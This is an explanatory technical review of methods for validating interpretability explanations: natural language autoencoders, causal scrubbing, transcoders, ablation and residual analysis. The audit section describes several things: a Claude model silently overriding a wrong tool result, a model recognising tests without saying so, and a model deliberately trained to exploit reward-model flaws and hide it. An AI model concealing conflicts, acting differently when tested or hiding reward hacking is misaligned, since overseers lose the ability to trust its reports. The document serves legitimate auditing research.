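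### Editing an explanation

An intervention can test whether a network uses the information in an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". In the explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations at the line break.

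At sufficient strength, the edit removed "rabbit" from the completions, and Opus 4.6 rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the model's behaviour. The explanation had identified something that influenced the rhyme, but the reconstructed activation was too inaccurate, or too small a part of the plan, to substitute for the original.

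The second experiment avoids the possible objection that adding any vector related to mice would make the model write "mouse". The system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

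Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest that the added vector may instead act like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

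### Use in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, and seldom to any other foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language.

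In another case, a calculation tool was set up to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An analysis of SAE features supported this, because features for "ends with 91" were active before the model called the tool. In both cases, an independent method was used to test a hypothesis that came from the explanations.

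In the audit, the researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that they flagged 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model itself had not mentioned a test in the destructive coding runs.

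Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of test awareness changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, rose or fell when they added vectors meant to strengthen or weaken that awareness, and tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The three checks show that the measure tracks something that distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't establish that what it tracks is a belief.

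The percentages also depend on the flagging rule. If one in 1,000 explanations wrongly mentioned a test, reading 50 explanations per response would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The rule can also miss real awareness of being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the explanations revealed this awareness less often than the model's own words did, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage.

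A harder trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They trained it on documents about an invented study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide this. An AI agent had to discover that the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, all came from exploiting these flaws. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

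This is an improvement, although the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Success also depended on the layer, because NLAs trained on a later one mentioned individual habits but not their common cause. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study, and it could have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activations. This may not matter to an auditor who only needs a lead, but it matters to anyone who treats the explanation as a description of the activations.

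### Starting from false descriptions

Other researchers used Anthropic's published code to test how much an NLA depends on the summaries it first learns from. They trained two NLAs on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from sincere summaries written by Claude, and the other from false statements that Claude wrote about each text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts.

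| Stage | Measure | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the supervised stage | FVE | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| After the supervised stage | Plausible claims | 21% | 0.08% |
| After reinforcement learning | FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| After reinforcement learning | Plausible claims | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text, since nobody knows the full truth about the activations. The two NLAs finished with almost the same FVE, though one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's explanations less truthful than they were at the start.

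The researchers propose two reasons why summaries containing false statements can still allow a good reconstruction. First, a few true statements may be enough. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may vary consistently with the text. If texts about exercise always led to the same false claims about books, a reconstructor could learn to associate those claims with exercise.

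Training did remove some kinds of falsehood. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the verbaliser first copied the sentence, then dropped it completely within 100 training steps. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, the share of explanations mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. An explanation has limited space, and a statement that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, so training removes it. But a false statement that varies with the input can help the reconstructor and therefore survive.

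Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the researchers trained on a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. Larger models may do better. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more truthful claims with an FVE of only 0.61, another sign that FVE and truthfulness can diverge.

### Whether a reader can reject a false account

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in every explanation and the reconstructor swapped them back. The FVE would stay the same, but readers would believe the opposite of what was meant.

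Denamganaï then tested whether readers could use explanations from NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B to pick out a true account of a conversation from fluent rivals with one or two altered claims. On the scoring scale, 0% matched a baseline with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. A language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the NLA explanation, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The explanations were much better for recognising which conversation they came from, so they had captured the topic but lost most of the details that separated true accounts from close rivals.

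An NLA is most valuable for facts that are not written in the conversation, since a validator can read the others there, but the evidence on these unwritten facts is mixed. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer an essay writer's native language, a book's historical period and a blogger's age. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations than when it read the text. The explanations had revealed information that the model could not report when asked directly.

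Explanations have done worse at identifying why a model gave an answer. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the answer by also running the model without the hint. A simple probe could detect the hint's effect from the activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave AI agents a transcript and asked whether the model would behave differently if the prompt changed. Some agents could also use NLAs or other tools that read activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that agents did no better with these tools than with the transcript alone.

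### Checking an explanation claim by claim

A validator can use these results to check an NLA explanation in six steps. The first three also suit descriptions of single features.

1. **Separate the claims.** Split the explanation into statements that could each be true or false. Keep claims about the text apart from claims about what the model plans, believes or will do. Define vague words such as "related" before looking at the results.

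2. **Check claims about the text.** Mark each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and report all three numbers. A high error rate here is a reason to distrust the claims that nobody can check. A low one is weaker reassurance, particularly if the NLA was trained to make fewer factual errors. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps, which improved accuracy. Applying the same reward for longer made the explanations vague.

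3. **Offer close alternatives.** For each important claim, write a false version that is equally fluent and specific. Ask a reader who sees only the explanation to choose between them, then repeat the test with an explanation from an unrelated input. The difference between the two success rates shows how much the explanation helps.

4. **Change one claim at a time.** Reverse a claim, pass the edited explanation through the reconstructor and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this for 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA and found a clear effect for only about 2%. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be present. An effect does not prove a claim true either. In artificial tests, Dingeto found false wording that the reconstructor relied on as a private code. Most of that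 dependence disappeared with an independently trained reconstructor, so a validator should use one where possible.

5. **Look for repetition.** Read the explanations at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur across several positions are more likely to be true. Repetition is only modest support, since the same verbaliser can make the same mistake each time.

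6. **Test claims about the model independently.** Work out what would happen if the claim were true and what would happen if a rival claim were true instead. Then change the prompt, search the training data, fit a probe or intervene on the activations to see which prediction holds. Report how many positions and explanations were examined before the claim turned up, and do not count the absence of a claim as evidence that the model lacks the corresponding state.

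## Intervening on the network to test the mechanism

Two surrogates that give the same outputs can predict different effects from changing a value inside the network. Suppose a validator finds a component in the ordinary part of the toy network, 3x₁ + 4x₂, whose value is 3 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. One surrogate describes the component as u = x₁ + x₂ and the output as 3u + x₂. Another describes it as v = 3x₁ and the output as v + 4x₂. Both give the network's output of 11. The validator then sets the component to 0 and runs the rest of the network. The surrogate with u predicts an output of 2, and the one with v predicts 8. If the output stays at 11, the network does not use the component on this input, and both surrogates are wrong about it.

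### Ablation and swapped activations

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Researchers replace the component's activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on a different input. The choice of replacement can affect the result. Suppose a component always outputs 10 and later layers subtract 10. The component carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero shifts the later activations and may ruin the output. Using the average avoids this problem but can cause another. If a component always outputs either 1 or −1 and its average is 0, replacing it with the average gives later layers a value they never normally receive.

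An activation copied from another input is a value that the component really produces. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to find the parts of a network responsible for a task, describes a standard copying experiment with the language model GPT-2 small. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". If John gives the drink instead, the right completion is "Mary". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the first with some activations copied from the second. If copying one component's activation changes the answer to "Mary", that component carries information about who gave the drink. To test a whole circuit, the experimenter copies the activations of everything outside it from the second run and checks that the answer is still "John". Even this small model has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, with roughly 32,000 connections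 between them.

Ablating one component at a time can miss important ones, because networks often contain backups. If either of two components can supply the answer, removing just one changes nothing, and a validator who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a whole mechanism involves many claims, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests them together. The researcher draws a diagram of the proposed steps and assigns each step to a part of the network. If the diagram is correct, swapping certain activations should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The procedure makes as many of these swaps as it can at the same time.

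For example, suppose that in the diagram, component A checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component C plays no role. On the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure can replace A's value with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. It cannot use that input for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's value can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output and picks a new input for each step. If the network uses information that the diagram omits, the swaps scramble that information and performance falls.

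Redwood Research used interventions to test explanations of a three-layer transformer that judges whether a sequence of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. Its researchers believed that two attention heads checked whether the sequence started with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that a third head checked the nesting depth at every position. They scored each explanation by loss recovered, with zero set at the loss after shuffling the network's answers among the inputs.

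| Explanation tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What each of the three heads checks | 93% |
| The same, plus where the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus how the third head checks the depth | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The test helped the researchers improve their explanation. An earlier version of the top-row explanation left out the check for an opening bracket at the start and recovered only 88%. More detailed explanations generally score lower because they permit more swaps, which gives any mistake more chances to lower the result.

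These percentages make the explanations look better than they are. The original network has a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling its answers raises this to 4.30, because the network is very confident and confident errors raise the loss sharply. Only 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which counts as recovering 87%. The full explanation, at 72%, does worse than this constant guess. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because scrubbing leaves the network as confident as before, so its errors add more to the loss than a cautious guesser's would. With a version of the explanation in the second row, the network still classified 87% of sequences correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

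A higher score can also be misleading. In one experiment, the researchers split the third head's input into pieces and claimed that certain pieces each carried the depth information. This more specific claim should have scored no better than the general one, but loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%. The score rose because drawing the pieces from different inputs diluted a signal that the explanation missed. The researchers suggest letting an adversary choose among the permitted swaps. One of them later wrote that it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew what the scores meant. The negative results contributed to the group's decision to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

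### Building a replacement model

Causal scrubbing requires an explanation to test. Researchers can form one by studying a replacement model, because they can read its parts and trace how those parts affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues build their replacement model in four steps.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to predict the output of every MLP block. The largest one for their 18-layer network has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active at each token, and leaves a normalised error of about 11.5%.
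2. They run the network with the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. Attention works as usual.
3. For one chosen prompt, they freeze two sets of numbers at the values they had in the original network. One is the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others. The other is the normalisation factors, by which the network divides activations to control their size.
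4. They add an error node at every layer and position. It holds the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction on this prompt.

With these numbers frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the words of the prompt, earlier features and error nodes, so the researchers can draw the computation as a graph with a number on every arrow.

Without steps 3 and 4, the replacement model's top answer matched the network's on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard because the researchers kept only those that the network answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because the transcoder learned from the real network's activations but now receives activations distorted by its own earlier errors. Some newer replacement models agree with their networks much more often. *What Happens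 Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a network with 0.6 billion weights, but the study used prompts from its own set of tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

With steps 3 and 4, the match on the chosen prompt is exact. This is no evidence of fidelity, because the researchers calculate the correction from the right answer. For an MLP with input a and a transcoder TC, the corrected output is

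TC(a) + [MLP(a) − TC(a)] = MLP(a),

however bad the transcoder is. One that always output zero would also match perfectly, with the error nodes doing all the work. Suppose the network computes x² and the surrogate computes 5x. At x = 3 the network gives 9 and the surrogate gives 15, so the error node is −6 and the corrected surrogate gives 9. If x then rises to 4 and the error node stays fixed, the corrected surrogate gives 14, but the network gives 16.

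Error nodes show where the replacement model is incomplete. They influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where their values come from. On one prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the words. On another prompt, the network refused a malware request written in jumbled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

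Freezing attention also leaves part of the mechanism unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why attention selected that word.

### Changing the replacement model and the network together

Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness by how closely the replacement model and the network agree after both are changed in the same way. They also test individual graphs by changing features in the network. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. The graph showed one pathway that found the last digit from 6 and 9, and another that estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6, the last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The final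 8 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself. But by the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, and the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into two pathways, but not the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence the graphs assigned to each pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and in the network, both with attention frozen. One layer later, the shifts in the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better but showed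 signs of being slightly less faithful to the network's mechanism.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. When attention is frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next feature will almost certainly agree with the graph, because the same fixed weights determine both. The harder test is whether the change also affects later features and the output as predicted. In their case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features together and reported results for the layer where the effect was largest. Some changes had a clear effect only at several times the feature's normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse.

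### A transcoder that memorises

Nobody knows the true steps of a large language model, so it is hard to tell whether an unexpected result comes from the surrogate or from the experiment. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network whose steps are known. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly these steps.

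Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the transcoder's training data. Even when p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that responded specifically to p and output p. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p. The network doesn't treat p specially, but the transcoder learned to do so because activating one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty. Memorisation depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

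Suppose a simplified memorising feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. At p this gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the network returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In the surrogate, each output depends on all three inputs, whereas in the network each depends on only one. Olah presents the experiment as preliminary, but it shows that a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the network doesn't use, even in a very simple case.

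When a network's steps are known, researchers can also measure how far a transcoder's features are from the true ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) did this in a transformer built for such tests. The transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but the directions its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45°. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

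### A transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in another way. In a one-week project, researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where every input is 1 or −1. The four neurons in its first layer compute

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The values g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer computes the answer as ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

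A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four each detected one input combination for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected equal pairs. The surrogate therefore computes the answer directly from the inputs, without using the intermediate values. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one did use the intermediate values, as the network does.

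Intervening on e exposes the surrogate's mistake. If a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, then e and g are 1 and the answer is 1. Setting e to 0 changes the network's answer to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The surrogate's answer does not depend on e, so the surrogate predicts no change.

The training objective favors this shortcut. Representing the intermediate step would require extra active features in the second layer, but a feature already active in the first layer can write to later layers with little added penalty. Ameisen and colleagues base each feature's penalty on its activation multiplied by the length of the vector of all its output weights. If a feature writes with equal strength to four layers, this length is √4 = 2 times what it would be for one layer, while four separate features would incur 4 times the penalty. The penalty also levels off for large values, so writing to more layers adds even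 less.

The same researchers looked for signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained similarly, did not have this imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all the influence on the output to the first two layers, while with separate transcoders the total influence grew steadily with depth.

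The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that Gemma had simply memorised the text. The intervention on the invented licence is evidence that Gemma uses some general grammar here, but it does not show which graph is right overall. The researchers acknowledge that some of the structure found with the separate transcoders may not exist in Gemma.

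Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that merging steps across layers carries this risk. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read if the later features merely repeat the earlier one, but it hides any later exchange in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. A validator can distinguish the cases by blocking the signal between the layers. If the behaviour survives, the layers were probably repeating the same feature, and if it fails, the later layer was probably using an intermediate result.

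In one objection to the XOR result, a reader asked to see inputs on which the surrogate gives the wrong output, such as numbers other than 1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers replied that two ways of multiplying can agree on every number and still use different steps. A skipped step makes a claim about the mechanism false even if it never causes a wrong prediction.

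Another reader pointed out that one layer is enough to compute this function and suggested that the licence example might be a single missed feature. The researchers answered that their network does use two layers, and that the penalty encourages leaving out intermediate features. They raise a fairer objection themselves: a lookup table is practical for 16 inputs but may not be for real text. A third reader had tried penalizing the weights to each layer separately in Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This result casts doubt on the proposed fix and suggests that the square-root discount may not be the main cause.

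These results also limit what high agreement can show. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* looked for a certain kind of circuit in its smallest network, found none, and argues that the 98.7% agreement rules out a poor replacement model as the reason. But the XOR surrogate lacked one of its network's steps even though it agreed with the network on every input.

### Matching how outputs respond to small changes

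A possible remedy is to train the transcoder on the effects of interventions. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of slopes that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input. In the absolute-value example, the network's slopes at p for the first three numbers are 1 when input and output have the same position and 0 otherwise. For the simplified memorising feature, all nine slopes are 1, so six are wrong even though the surrogate's output at p is exactly right.

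Olah adds a penalty for this mismatch,

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²,

where J_MLP and J_TC are the two tables of slopes and the squared length is the sum of the squared differences. Computing full tables would be very expensive for a large model. Olah instead compares how the two outputs respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model this removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features were still slightly off.

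The comparison would also reveal the skipped step in the XOR network. When both pairs differ, the slope of the answer with respect to e is 1 in the network's second layer and 0 in the surrogate's.

The method has two known weaknesses. A transcoder can correct the slopes artificially by adding features that have large weights but are barely active, which adds little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that it also uses for other features, small changes to the input will affect those other features slightly. Olah regards these side effects as noise that a readable surrogate should leave out.

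Existing transcoders are far from that limit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely the slopes of six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models aligned with those of the real MLPs. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simple baseline that kept only some of the MLP's own neurons. Transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for almost all the alignment, and the other features on their own reached only about 0.1 in most layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly beat a similar neuron baseline on reconstruction and readability. The studies used different models and transcoders, but together they suggest that a transcoder can improve on neurons in both respects and still describe the layer's responses less accurately.

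### How much the scores depend on the experiment

Intervention scores have weaknesses of their own. Much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from ablation tests of circuits. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, identified six choices that define such a test:

- the size of the units, such as whole attention heads or single features
- whether to ablate the units themselves or the connections between them
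- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or a value from another input
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain ones
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the published studies they compared made all of these choices the same way. Their scores are therefore hard to compare, even when they are all called "faithfulness".

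The score may also be for a different circuit from the one described to readers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the circuits of SAE features that Marks and colleagues interpreted in one study were smaller ones with a faithfulness of 0.21. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams in their case studies, because these leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

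A circuit can score well on a single input by accident. Suppose a network adds contributions of 3, 4 and −4 to get 3. A circuit with only the first contribution gives the right answer. Adding the second, which is also part of the mechanism, changes the answer to 7. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes cases like this, where a larger circuit scores worse, and proposes a more pessimistic score that cannot get worse as the circuit grows.

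The measured effect of an intervention also depends on which inputs are sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three standard language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In GPT-2 they measured the exact effect of swapping activations on each connection. The effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. Estimates from a common shortcut, which uses gradients to save computation, often had a standard deviation larger than their average.

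They then built 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. This procedure, called bootstrapping, shows how much a result depends on the particular examples. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

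| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Share of answers that differ from the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples of the same task | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

For two circuits of 20 connections each, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 14 connections. The paraphrasing figures are not fully comparable with the others because they leave out one of the three tasks.

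Changing the method could matter even more than changing the data. On a task where the network had to complete a date range with a later year, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across inputs and used swapped values instead of average ones. The original method found a circuit with 28 connections and the new one found a circuit with 10, but the two circuits shared only 3 connections. They disagreed with the network almost equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs, so there was no reason to prefer either circuit on this measure.

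The network may still have a definite mechanism despite this instability. Some of the instability may come from small samples or the gradient shortcut. The overlap measure also gives trivial and essential connections equal weight, so the circuits might still share their essential connections. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, varying the intervention and reporting how the circuit changes. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.

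## Examining what the surrogate leaves out

A network normally gives the same output for the same input, so a surrogate's residual is seldom pure noise. It consists of what the surrogate missed and mistakes it added. A validator can look for structure in the residual by plotting it against the inputs, trying to predict it, comparing its effect on the network with that of random errors of the same size, and removing or restoring it to see how the network responds.

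### Plotting and predicting the residual

Suppose the network computes f = x² + 2z, where x and z are independent standard normal variables. The best linear surrogate is g = 1 + 2z, with an FVE of 0.67. Its residual, x² − 1, averages 0 and is uncorrelated with x and z, so a table of correlations would miss the remaining structure. A plot of the residual against x shows a U-shaped curve that falls from 3 at x = −2 to −1 at x = 0 and rises back to 3 at x = 2. The surrogate lacks a term in x², although x is already one of its inputs.

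Averaging the residual separately for each group can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall average. If the residual averages 2 in one half of the data and −2 in the other, its overall average is 0, but the surrogate's output is on average too low for the first half and too high for the second. A few isolated large residuals may come from a rare behaviour, which the next section covers.

Plots are less useful when the residual depends on combinations of many inputs. In that case, the validator can fit a second, more flexible model to the residual and score it on held-out data. If this model predicts the residual well, the surrogate left out something that could have been predicted from its own inputs. If it doesn't, the residual may depend on an input the validator doesn't have, or on a pattern too complicated for the second model or for the amount of data.

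### Testing for a missing input

Auditors of commercial risk scores often lack some of the information used to produce them. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, devised a test for auditors who cannot query the scoring model but have each person's score, some of the inputs, and a record of what later happened to that person. The auditor uses the available inputs to fit two readable models. The mimic model predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts the real outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Each model is a sum of one curve per input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs, so the auditor can compare the two models input by input.

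The test measures the correlation between the errors of the mimic model and the outcome model. If the score depends on a missing input that also helps predict the outcome, both models will tend to be wrong about the same people. Suppose the score is x + u and the outcome is x + u plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3, where x and u are independent standard normal variables and the auditor sees only x. The mimic model's error is u and the outcome model's error is u plus the noise, so the errors have a correlation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. Real outcomes are hard to predict, so even an important missing input may produce only a weak correlation.

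Tan and colleagues applied the test to four scores. The test requires no access to the scoring model, so it would work the same way for a neural network.

| Score | What it is meant to predict | Mimic model's error (RMSE) | Correlation between errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-offending | 2.0 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Chicago police score | Involvement in a shooting | 17.2 on a scale of 0 to 500 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
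| Lending Club rating | Loan default | 2.6 on a scale of 2 to 36 | At most 0.03 |
| Stop-and-frisk rule | Possession of a weapon | 0.00 on a scale of 0 to 5 | At most 0.03 |

For two of the scores, Tan and colleagues could check the mimic model against known facts. The stop-and-frisk rule, which other researchers had built from New York police records, gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a bulge in the clothing and 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity. The mimic model recovered these numbers from data with 40 inputs and gave all the remaining inputs a weight of zero. The Chicago police had said their score used only 8 of the 16 inputs in the data they released. The mimic model relied on those eight and not on the rest, which included race and sex.

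COMPAS was the only score with clear evidence of a missing input. The two models' errors might also be correlated because sums of curves cannot express some pattern in the data, making both models fail on the same people. But random forests, which are much more flexible, predicted the COMPAS score no better. A shortage of data was not the main problem either. Adding about 3,000 people to the mimic model's training data lowered its error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

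The test does not identify the missing input, and it cannot detect one that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome. It shows why the earlier dispute about race and COMPAS is hard to settle with these data. The mimic model assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white people, than the outcome model did. If an important input is missing, the mimic model's race term may partly reflect that input's effect.

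### Predicting an autoencoder's errors

An SAE receives the complete list of activations it has to reproduce, so it has no missing input. It may still leave out features that it has not learned. Researchers call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the linear map B that best predicts the residual e = a − â from the activations a, by minimising the average of ‖Ba − e‖². They then split the residual into two parts:

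linear error = Ba

nonlinear error = e − Ba.

A simple case shows why this split might be informative. Suppose a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃, where the three directions are at right angles, and the SAE has learned only d₁ and d₂. The residual is c₃d₃, which a linear map can extract from a by projecting onto d₃. Now suppose the SAE has learned d₃ but outputs zero for it whenever c₃ is below 1. The residual is then c₃d₃ when c₃ is below 1 and zero otherwise. No linear map of a can reproduce this error, which the SAE itself introduced.

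Engels and colleagues tested 329 published SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted B to 150,000 activations and scored it on another 97,000. B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The squared length of the residual was easier to predict, with a weighted sum of the activations explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance.

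In the middle layers, larger SAEs with the same number of active features had less linear error but almost the same amount of nonlinear error. Suppose a small SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and half of that error is linear. If a larger SAE leaves 20% unexplained and the nonlinear part is still 15%, the linear share of the error has fallen from a half to a quarter. If the trend continues, no increase in size will remove the 15% that is nonlinear. Allowing more features to be active at once reduced the nonlinear error, but it also makes each explanation longer.

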